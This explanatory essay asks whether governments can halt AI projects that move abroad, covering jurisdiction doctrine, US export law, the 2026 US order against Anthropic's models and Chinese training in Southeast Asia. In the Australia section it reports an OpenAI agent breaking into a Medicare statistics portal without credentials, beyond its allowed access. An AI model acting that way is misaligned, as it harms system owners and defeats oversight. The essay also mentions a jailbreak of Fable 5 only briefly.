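# Can One Government Halt an AI Project That Moves Abroad?

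## What a government may order, and where it can enforce it

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, judge cases and compel obedience. A steelworks usually has its plant, workforce and registered office in one country, so it is rarely difficult to tell which state has jurisdiction over it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can operate across several countries. A company with its head office in California can train a model in a Norwegian data centre, on chips made in Taiwan, and sell it in Brazil. If a government orders the company to stop, the company may try to continue in another country.

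Recent cases include an American export order of June 2026 against the developer Anthropic and a Chinese order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved to Singapore. A "halt order" is any binding government instruction to stop training, deploying or transferring an AI model. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer before it moves, usually where it has its headquarters. The host state is the country where the relocated company, data centre or model ends up.

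### What a developer could move

A developer under a halt order might take five things abroad, of which chips are the heaviest. "Compute" means both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the processing they supply. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at the border under export controls, which are licensing rules on sending goods, software or technology abroad, or on releasing them to foreigners.

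Under remote access, a developer uses someone else's chips over a network, usually through a cloud company. It can move to another country without shipping hardware by signing a new contract, provided that enough chips are available there. A model's weights are the file of learned numbers that, together with its software, makes up the working model. The weights can be sent abroad like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

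Staff carry know-how that the weights do not contain. American law recognises this by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. A company's legal seat, the place of its incorporation or head office, normally determines which state it belongs to. A company can move its seat and its machines separately.

It also matters whether the government wants to stop the developer from training a model or from offering it to users. In training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights until it performs well. Offering the model means running the finished weights to answer users' requests, which the developer can do from many data centres at once. The line between the two has blurred. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that gains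 increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining the model for particular tasks and giving it more computing power while it works out an answer. An order that stops only the initial training run therefore leaves a developer who still holds the weights considerable room to improve the model.

### Making rules and using force

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for conduct, including some conduct abroad. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority of its courts to try a particular person or company. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance by seizure, arrest or shutdown, and a state normally has it only on its own territory. A government needs prescriptive jurisdiction over a project to lawfully order a halt, and if it lacks enforcement jurisdiction, it must rely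 on the company to obey or another state to help.

The classic statement of the difference comes from a court case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the police asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only the state whose flag his ship flew could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

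In September 1927 the judges ruled that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". They also held that, inside its own territory, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws and courts to events abroad, without having to point to a rule that allows it. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

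Turkey could enforce its law against Demons because he had sailed into a Turkish port. Had the *Lotus* turned back for Marseilles, Turkish law would still have applied to him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there. Similarly, a country that orders an AI developer to stop cannot enforce the order itself if the developer has no office, staff, money or customers in that country.

There is still disagreement over how much freedom the judgment leaves to lawmakers. On a broad reading, a state may do anything that no rule forbids, so it could legislate for a training run anywhere on earth. Serdy (2026), a lawyer at the University of Southampton who defends the result, does not think the case requires that reading. He points out that modern textbooks start instead from the principle that a state has jurisdiction over its own territory, and over events outside it only in a limited number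 of situations. Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 also reversed the outcome for ship collisions, so that only the flag state or the accused sailor's own state may now prosecute. The judgment's underlying reasoning has held up better than its outcome. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal found that India and Italy both had jurisdiction over the shooting of two Indian fishermen by Italian soldiers aboard an Italian merchant ship.

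Serdy treats overlap of this kind as ordinary. He worries about a state with a weak connection acting quickly and displacing the law of a state with a stronger one, and he faults unilateral sanctions when governments use them that way. The dispute hardly matters for a home state that gives orders to its own company, since the connection is plain, but it matters a great deal for a government that wants to halt a foreign company's project in a third country.

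### The accepted grounds, and the doubtful ones

**Territory** is the least controversial basis for a government's orders. A state may regulate any data centre on its soil, whoever owns or rents it, and may send in the police if the operator refuses to comply. Norway, for example, would be within its powers to order a data centre in Norway to cut off an American tenant.

The **effects** principle extends a government's territorial jurisdiction to conduct abroad that has results inside the country. The Permanent Court of International Justice relied on it in a 1927 case about deaths on a Turkish ship, which the court treated for this purpose like Turkish soil. The principle is easy to apply to physical harm but harder to apply to purely economic effects, because nearly any large business has some effect nearly everywhere. Governments have long disagreed about how direct and substantial an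 effect must be.

A similar case involving AI arose in Australia in June 2026. An internal agent of the American company OpenAI had been assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The company also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company wrote to the Australians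 on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

Under the reasoning of the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, Australia's right to apply its own criminal law to this looks solid. The instructions ran on an Australian agency's server, much as the deaths occurred on the *Boz-Kourt*, and the location of OpenAI's computers does not affect that point. Lack of intent did not prevent jurisdiction in 1927 either, although France argued that an unintended death could not place the offence on the Turkish ship.

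OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at an Australian parliamentary committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's own email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that point, the government was still considering whether anyone had broken Australian law.

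By November the Australian government had decided to change the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and planned a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The review also suggested an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically committed a crime. The obstacle seems to be the wording of the offences, which legislators wrote with human hackers in mind, rather than a lack of jurisdiction.

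Australia could best put pressure on OpenAI through the company's interests in Australia, though this would not let it stop a training run in Texas. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (TimesLIVE, 2026) reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both had partnerships with what would be some of the country's biggest data centres, and that those projects were awaiting government clearance when the news broke. Experts quoted in the article thought the breach might affect planning decisions. They also expected a tougher line to strain relations with Washington, which already resents Australia's rules for American platforms.

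**Nationality** lets a state give orders to its own citizens and companies wherever they are. It is the natural basis for a home state's halt order, since a company incorporated in the United States is still American when it trains a model in Norway. In October 2022 the United States forbade its citizens and residents, including those who lived and worked in China, to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories without a licence.

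The same ground gives a state a jurisdictional hook (a basis for claiming authority abroad) over foreign data centres that its own companies operate. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. That share is rough because they used investment value as a stand-in for computing power, counted planned projects along with finished ones, and could name no operator for 36% of the value. They also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Congress settled part of the jurisdictional question for stored data in the CLOUD Act of 2018, after a dispute over Microsoft emails held in Ireland.

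The nationality of subsidiaries is contentious. A Norwegian subsidiary of an American parent is usually considered a Norwegian company. The United States can order the parent to use its votes on the subsidiary's board, but an order to the subsidiary itself treats ownership as nationality. Other governments have resisted this, in some cases with blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey specified foreign orders.

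**Protection of state security** allows a state to punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its basic functions. The standard cases are counterfeiting its currency, forging its passports and spying on it. A government could argue that this ground also covers a foreign laboratory that trains a model able to break into its power grid. The argument is easier to make if the laboratory intends to use the model that way. Training a very capable general-purpose model with no hostile plan is very different from the standard cases, and a state that relied on this ground alone would be asking other states to accept a new use of it.

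**National origin of goods** is the most doubtful ground for jurisdiction and, for AI, probably the most useful. The United States controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The rules still apply to an American chip after its first sale, so a dealer in Malaysia may need a US licence to resell it to a buyer in a third country. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with specified American technology or equipment. Most advanced chips depend on such technology at some stage of production, so the rule covers chips from factories with no American owner.

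Supporters can argue that a buyer who wants American technology accepts the conditions that come with it, and that the United States could have refused the sale. Opponents can reply that a chip has no nationality, so once a Malaysian company owns it in Malaysia, American law is regulating what a foreign company does with its own property in its own country. On this view, neither territory nor nationality gives the United States a basis for doing so. European governments took this position in 1982, during a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. Many foreign companies comply with the American rules anyway, mostly because BIS can put them on its Entity List, which cuts a listed party off from controlled goods unless the supplier has a licence.

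### When American statutes stop at the border

International law sets the outer limit on what a government may order, but a state's own law may be much narrower. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, American courts assume that Congress legislates for conduct inside the United States unless a statute clearly indicates otherwise.

The Supreme Court gave the presumption its modern force in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange, and they sued in New York over alleged deception at the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida. For decades, lower courts had asked whether enough of the conduct or its effects occurred in the United States. The justices rejected that test and held that the main anti-fraud provision of the securities laws covers only securities listed on American exchanges and domestic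 transactions in other securities, so the conduct in Florida could not support the investors' claim. Within a month, Congress passed a provision meant to restore the older test for cases the government brings.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out a two-step method for deciding whether a statute applies abroad. A court first asks whether the statute gives a clear, affirmative indication that it does. If not, the court asks what the statute focuses on, and whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. The European Community and 26 of its member states had sued the tobacco company under RICO, the American racketeering statute, accusing it of taking part in an international money-laundering scheme. The justices found that parts of RICO cover foreign racketeering, because some of the underlying criminal statutes expressly apply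 abroad, but that a private plaintiff must show an injury inside the United States. The plaintiffs had waived their claims for domestic injury, so they lost.

If Congress required a licence for any training run above a certain size but did not mention other countries, an American company could train in Norway and argue that the law did not apply. The case would depend on the second step, which asks what the statute focuses on. The company would win if the focus is the training run, which happened in Norway, and lose if it is the corporate decision to train, which happened in California. Lawyers could argue about that for years, but Congress could settle it with a sentence in the statute about American companies' foreign operations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, expressly covers re-exports by foreign persons and certain activities of American persons "wherever located".

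### Rules for anyone who wants to sell

A government may be able to regulate an AI project through its customers even if the company, chips and data centres are all abroad, as the European Union's AI Act does. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), Article 2 applies the Act to AI systems and models that a provider places on the EU market or puts into service there, to systems whose outputs people use in the EU, and to businesses in the EU that deploy them. It does not matter where the system or model was trained. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, whom the regulator can contact. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of global revenue for the gravest breaches, and 15 million euros or 3% for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw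 or recall a general-purpose model.

The EU's control over AI sales in Europe attracts less protest than the American claim over chips, because the sales it regulates happen in Europe. Its influence can reach much further, since a developer that changes how it trains a model to satisfy EU rules has usually changed the model for users everywhere.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, along with models built solely for scientific research. If a company trains a model outside the EU, keeps the weights there and sells only to customers outside the EU, the Commission has nothing to withdraw. The same is true if a company uses a model only inside its own laboratories and nobody in the EU uses its output. This second case is plausible, since the model that broke into the Australian portal was unreleased.

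Yew and colleagues expect firms to look for such gaps. They study "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and one strategy they describe is for a firm to distance its systems from the EU market. They concede that the Act is too new for there to be much evidence of this, and they argue largely from precedents in other fields. The incentives they cite, such as compliance costs of up to 400,000 euros, would hardly influence a frontier developer, but a halt order might. Market access gives a government leverage only over a company that still wants the market, so a project whose backers would rather lose European revenue than stop has no reason to stay within the EU's reach.

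### One project, five states

A company could be incorporated in state A and train its model in a data centre in state B, on chips that engineers in A designed and a factory in C made. Most of its staff could be citizens of D who live in B, and it could sell access to customers in E.

| State | Who or what connects it | Rules it may make | What its officials can physically stop |
|---|---|---|---|
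| A | The company; the chip design | A halt order to the company, wherever it trains (nationality); licences for resale of the chips (national origin, contested) | Bank accounts, offices and directors in A; new chips and software leaving A |
| B | The data centre, the weights and the staff | Any rule for the training run (territory) | The power supply, the chips, the people, and any copy of the weights in B |
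| C | The factory | Export licences (territory); conditions on later use of the chips (national origin, contested) | Chips and spare parts that have not yet left C |
| D | The staff's citizenship | A ban on its citizens' work for the project (nationality) | Citizens who come home, and their property in D |
| E | The customers | Conditions of sale (territory and effects) | Sales and payments in E |

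All five governments may lawfully make some rule for this project, but only B can switch off the machines directly. A may still be able to stop the run without sending officials abroad. If A issues a halt order while the company's seat, money and directors are still there, the directors face fines or prison if they disobey, so they will probably phone the data centre and tell the engineers to shut the run down.

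If the directors move to B and sell the project to a new company incorporated there, A loses its claim on the developer as one of its nationals, though it keeps one on any director who is still its citizen. A can put the new company on a list like the Entity List to cut off further chips. It can also impose sanctions that freeze the company's assets within A's reach and bar A's banks and businesses from dealing with it. Over a year or two, these measures may deprive the project of parts, money and customers, but the chips already installed will keep running. To stop them, A needs B's help. It can ask for mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence or acts for another, but courts traditionally refuse to enforce a foreign state's public law, and B may well want the project.

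If B is the state that wants the project stopped, its police can close the hall in an afternoon, and no other state has grounds to object. But if the company had a day's warning or routinely kept a backup abroad, a copy of the weights is already in another country, and B has no more authority over that copy than A had over the chips.

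## The 2026 US export order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government used export law to make Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, withdraw two AI models. The government had no trouble enforcing the order because Anthropic is based in the US, but lawyers doubted that export law allowed it. Their arguments also bear on whether the same law could stop a developer from taking a model abroad.

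### Eighteen days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, the more capable model, was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic intended it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against use for hacking.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. American customers could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

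The government's reason came out indirectly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. He claimed that it gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused.

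Anthropic responded that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody can bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

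The public evidence does not settle who was right. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Rozenshtein also notes that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking skills, and that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department.

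On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented. In a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and he also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released its latest model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request but without any published order.

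Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Its new safeguards addressed the weakness the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness because it was serious, or only because doing so was an easy way to get the models back online. Anthropic also said it would coordinate with the government before offering Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence (MLex, 2026).

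### How a private letter became a worldwide ban

Most export controls work through a published list. A company looks up its product and the destination, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. Neither model was on the list, and the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put the weights of advanced models there. BIS instead used an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The bureau does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first.

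Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to block sales to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Paragraph (a) forbids exporters to supply an item without a licence if they know that it is meant for military intelligence in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence by notice when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to that use. The section covers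 "any item subject to the EAR", so the models did not have to be on the published list.

The other was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But in the text that FindLaw reproduces, those controls apply to technology that the government has already identified under the preceding subsection, through a process that includes public comment.

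On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick about this in a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process, and what facts supported a finding about military intelligence. Kessler partly answered in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, because an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That explains how BIS can send such a letter quickly, but not when the government identified the two models as an emerging technology, if it ever did.

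The letter required a licence for four kinds of transaction, which Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* sets out:

- sending or taking the model out of the United States "in any manner";
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- transferring it within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

A deemed export counts as a shipment to the foreign person's own country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Anthropic could apply for licences through an online portal, and it risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The licence requirement was to last until the Bureau of Industry and Security sent another letter.

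Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a handful of countries, so it clearly does not match a ban that covered Canadians, Danes and Japanese. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Commerce could reply that a Chinese or Russian officer can open an account from Toronto as easily as from Beijing. That is true, but the officer could also open one from Ohio under a false name, and the order did not cover American users.

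### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

Even if Lutnick chose the right provisions, they apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. A person who uses Fable 5 types a question and gets text back over the internet, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. So the government had to claim that a foreigner who only uses the model has in some sense received it.

For years BIS had told industry nearly the opposite. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that letting customers run programs on a company's computers over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. A provider that sent its customer controlled software or technical instructions would be exporting them. Since the service itself fell outside the rules, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, which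 Anthropic could not establish in June 2026.

BIS took the same approach to staff in a January 2011 opinion. According to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, the opinion found that monitoring and maintaining a cloud provider's servers does not give a foreign national a deemed export of the customers' data. Access to other controlled technology could still require a licence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) cautions that the opinion was limited to the facts of the request, which leaves BIS some room to decide differently about an AI model.

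The opinion closest to Fable 5's situation is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014). A company had asked about an online store whose customers use software on the seller's server without downloading it. The bureau found no export of software, even when the user was a foreign government and the software contained restricted encryption. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", and left open whether the information sent back to the user might need a licence.

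Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using Fable counts as a "release" of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology inside it, and that merely potential access does not count. The essay argues that Fable users never see the model's weights, design or source code, so treating an exchange of messages as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". Congress seems to have shared this doubt, since the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, a bill to bring remote use of controlled technology under export law.

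The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If enough answers let a competitor rebuild much of a model's ability, using the model becomes harder to distinguish from obtaining it.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly cannot. Under the EAR, showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but handing over object code is not, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source from it. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release,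 the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model one.

The analogy works for a foreign student using Fable 5 in Boston. It is weaker for a user in Berlin, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending controlled object code to Berlin is an actual export. The case for that user depends on the simpler point that Anthropic sends no code at all. Distillation also takes many queries, so it would justify limits on accounts that send them in bulk much more easily than a ban on a lawyer in Toronto who asks for help with a contract.

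Another theory treats the model's answers as technology, which avoids the problem of release. Rozenshtein, who finds the government's position at least plausible, points out that the EAR defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a user in Moscow, Anthropic has sent him information, and the qualification in the 2014 opinion fits that case rather well.

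This would support requiring a licence for certain answers, but the letter required one for both models in their entirety. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify the controlled items for which the models' answers were necessary. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban could be lawful only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters were too weak to catch the dangerous answers. Whether the ban was lawful would then depend largely on how bad the jailbreak was, which the two sides never agreed on.

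In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the broader case for the government. She argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and that it exists to control capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. This is a good argument that export law covers the models, but it gives less support to the claim that using a model is the same as receiving it. On that claim, the letter departed from seventeen years of BIS practice.

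BIS also had a route that did not require an export. In its 2009 opinion, it warned cloud providers that they would still need a licence for a service if they knew that it would directly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons in certain cases, because that rule covers Americans' activities as well as their exports. In January 2021, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* added American support for certain foreign military-intelligence users. On that basis, BIS could have sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to serve those users, whether or not a prompt is an export. But such an order would have been much narrower and could hardly have covered every foreigner.

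The Treasury Department's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, so there is precedent for regulating a service supplied from American servers. But those sanctions rest on a different statute with its own exemption for informational materials, and Harvard Law Review doubts that the Commerce Department can apply the Treasury's reading to the EAR.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

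A customer, not Anthropic, took these questions to court. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other law, and asked the judge to set the order aside. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that it also planned to ask for a preliminary order blocking enforcement. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain the ground it lost while its competitors kept working.

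Anthropic was not a party to the case. While negotiating with Commerce, it said publicly that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter, though it was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's blacklist. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the controls. The case ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

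BIS can therefore keep relying on its legal theory, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to rely on. It will also have very little time to get a ruling, because the government could end the case by withdrawing the letter. This ban lasted eighteen days, and the first lawsuit came on the eleventh day. When asked in July what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

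### What the order left alone

Kessler's word "dissemination" is accurate, because the letter restricted who could receive two named models. It halted their deployment and transfer but did not order Anthropic to stop training, and the company's other models stayed online. The four licence requirements did not prevent American employees from running Fable 5 inside the company, improving it, or training a larger successor in the United States.

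The order could have slowed training indirectly, through Anthropic's foreign staff. An engineer who works directly with the weights probably does receive a release of technology, so the deemed-export rule applies much more clearly to employees than to customers. Rozenshtein thought that a control on the weights might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and that over time it would make it very hard for American laboratories to secure foreign talent. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 after two weeks. A government that wanted to hold a project back could refuse such an exemption, and the developer would have to continue with only its citizen and permanent-resident staff.

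A direct ban on training would need a different law. If American engineers train a model in a Texas data centre and show it to no foreigner, there is no export or deemed export for BIS to license. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block the deployment of a dangerous model, and the company repeated the point on 12 June while objecting to how officials had done it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set up a proper licensing system if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Such a law could also cover training.

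### Could the same letter stop weights from leaving?

Suppose an American developer, expecting trouble at home, wants to copy its newest model to a data centre it owns in Norway. The doubts about prompts mostly don't apply, because the company would be sending the complete working model across the border. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. Mayer Brown's complaint that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology is also much weaker here, because the rescinded Biden rule had already treated weights that way.

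Owning the Norwegian site does not help the developer. The first requirement in the June letter covered sending the model out of the United States in any manner, even without a sale or change of owner. If the site belongs to a Norwegian subsidiary, the recipient is also a foreign person, because the EAR's definition includes companies not incorporated in the United States. A BIS official could forbid the transfer the same day by reusing the June letter with the names changed.

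The developer could still argue that a guarded building in Norway does not pose the unacceptable risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence that section 744.22 requires. BIS would probably answer that every additional copy creates another chance for theft, and that American agencies can do less to protect a copy abroad. A judge might well defer to the government on national security. The developer could also object again that the section 4817 process was skipped, but that might win it only a delay.

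A developer willing to give its model away has a better option. Section 734.7 exempts software that its owner has already distributed widely. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had a plausible claim to this exemption, though that seems generous because the company kept the model's weights private. The exemption would suit a developer that had publicly posted its weights before the letter came. BIS could then do little about the copies, but the developer would have given up most of its commercial advantage.

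Timing matters more than any of these arguments, because an "is informed" letter creates a requirement that did not exist the day before. A company that copied an unlisted model to Norway on Monday would normally have broken no rule if the letter arrived on Tuesday. According to Sacks, Anthropic knew before 12 June that officials wanted it to fix or withdraw Fable 5. A developer determined to leave could treat such a request as a warning to move its model before a letter arrived.

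The letter would still apply to the copy to some extent. The company would need a licence to send it from Norway to a third country, to give it to another Norwegian company or to let Norwegian engineers work on the weights. BIS would presumably say that the company also needed one to answer foreign customers' prompts. But American staff in Norway could run the model and keep training it without making any of the four kinds of transfer. To stop them, the United States would need an order covering training itself, addressed to the company or to American citizens.

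If the developer trained a successor in Norway from the start, there would be no finished weights to export from the United States. Its engineers would still need the training code and know-how from there, and BIS could list those in a letter too if it knew about the plan before the engineers left.

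## Chinese developers renting American chips in Southeast Asia

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have responded in part by training their models on the same chips in other countries. This is the best-documented case of AI training that moved abroad to escape a restriction, but the developers' home state, China, had not ordered them to stop. The restriction came from a third government, the United States, whose main leverage over them was that the chips were American.

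### Hard drives in the luggage

In March 2025 four engineers travelled from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases, the Wall Street Journal reported that June. Their employer, a Chinese company that the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. The report relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check the figures, but the scale is plausible. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make about 2,400 chips, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 to train its V3 model in late 2024.

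Citing unnamed sources, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and other Chinese companies were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The newspaper said they leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. There seem to be no public figures for how much of Alibaba's or ByteDance's training takes place abroad.

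Trade data fit these reports. As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten biggest importers of advanced AI chips, while demand fell in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But import figures don't show which chips Chinese companies rented, which served other customers, and which smugglers later moved to China.

### Why renting was lawful

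Before November 2026, American controls applied mainly to the movement of chips. A Malaysian company could import Nvidia servers without a licence, because Malaysia was not a restricted destination and the company was not Chinese. Renting those servers to a Chinese developer did not move the chips, and BIS had long told cloud providers that such a service was not an export. The same guidance made the June order against Anthropic hard to justify.

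The ban on American support for certain military-intelligence users still applied, but most people thought the law clearly allowed a commercial company to train a chatbot in Malaysia. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, complained that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, and proposed changing the statute.

### The headquarters rule and the stalled bill

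The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had closed an easier route in October 2023. The first controls depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could try to buy chips through a subsidiary in a third country. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required suppliers to get a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world if it was "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. ByteDance could no longer buy such chips for a data centre of its own in Malaysia, but it could apparently still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

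BIS restated the headquarters rule in May 2026. But renting through third countries remained "less settled" until November, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale.

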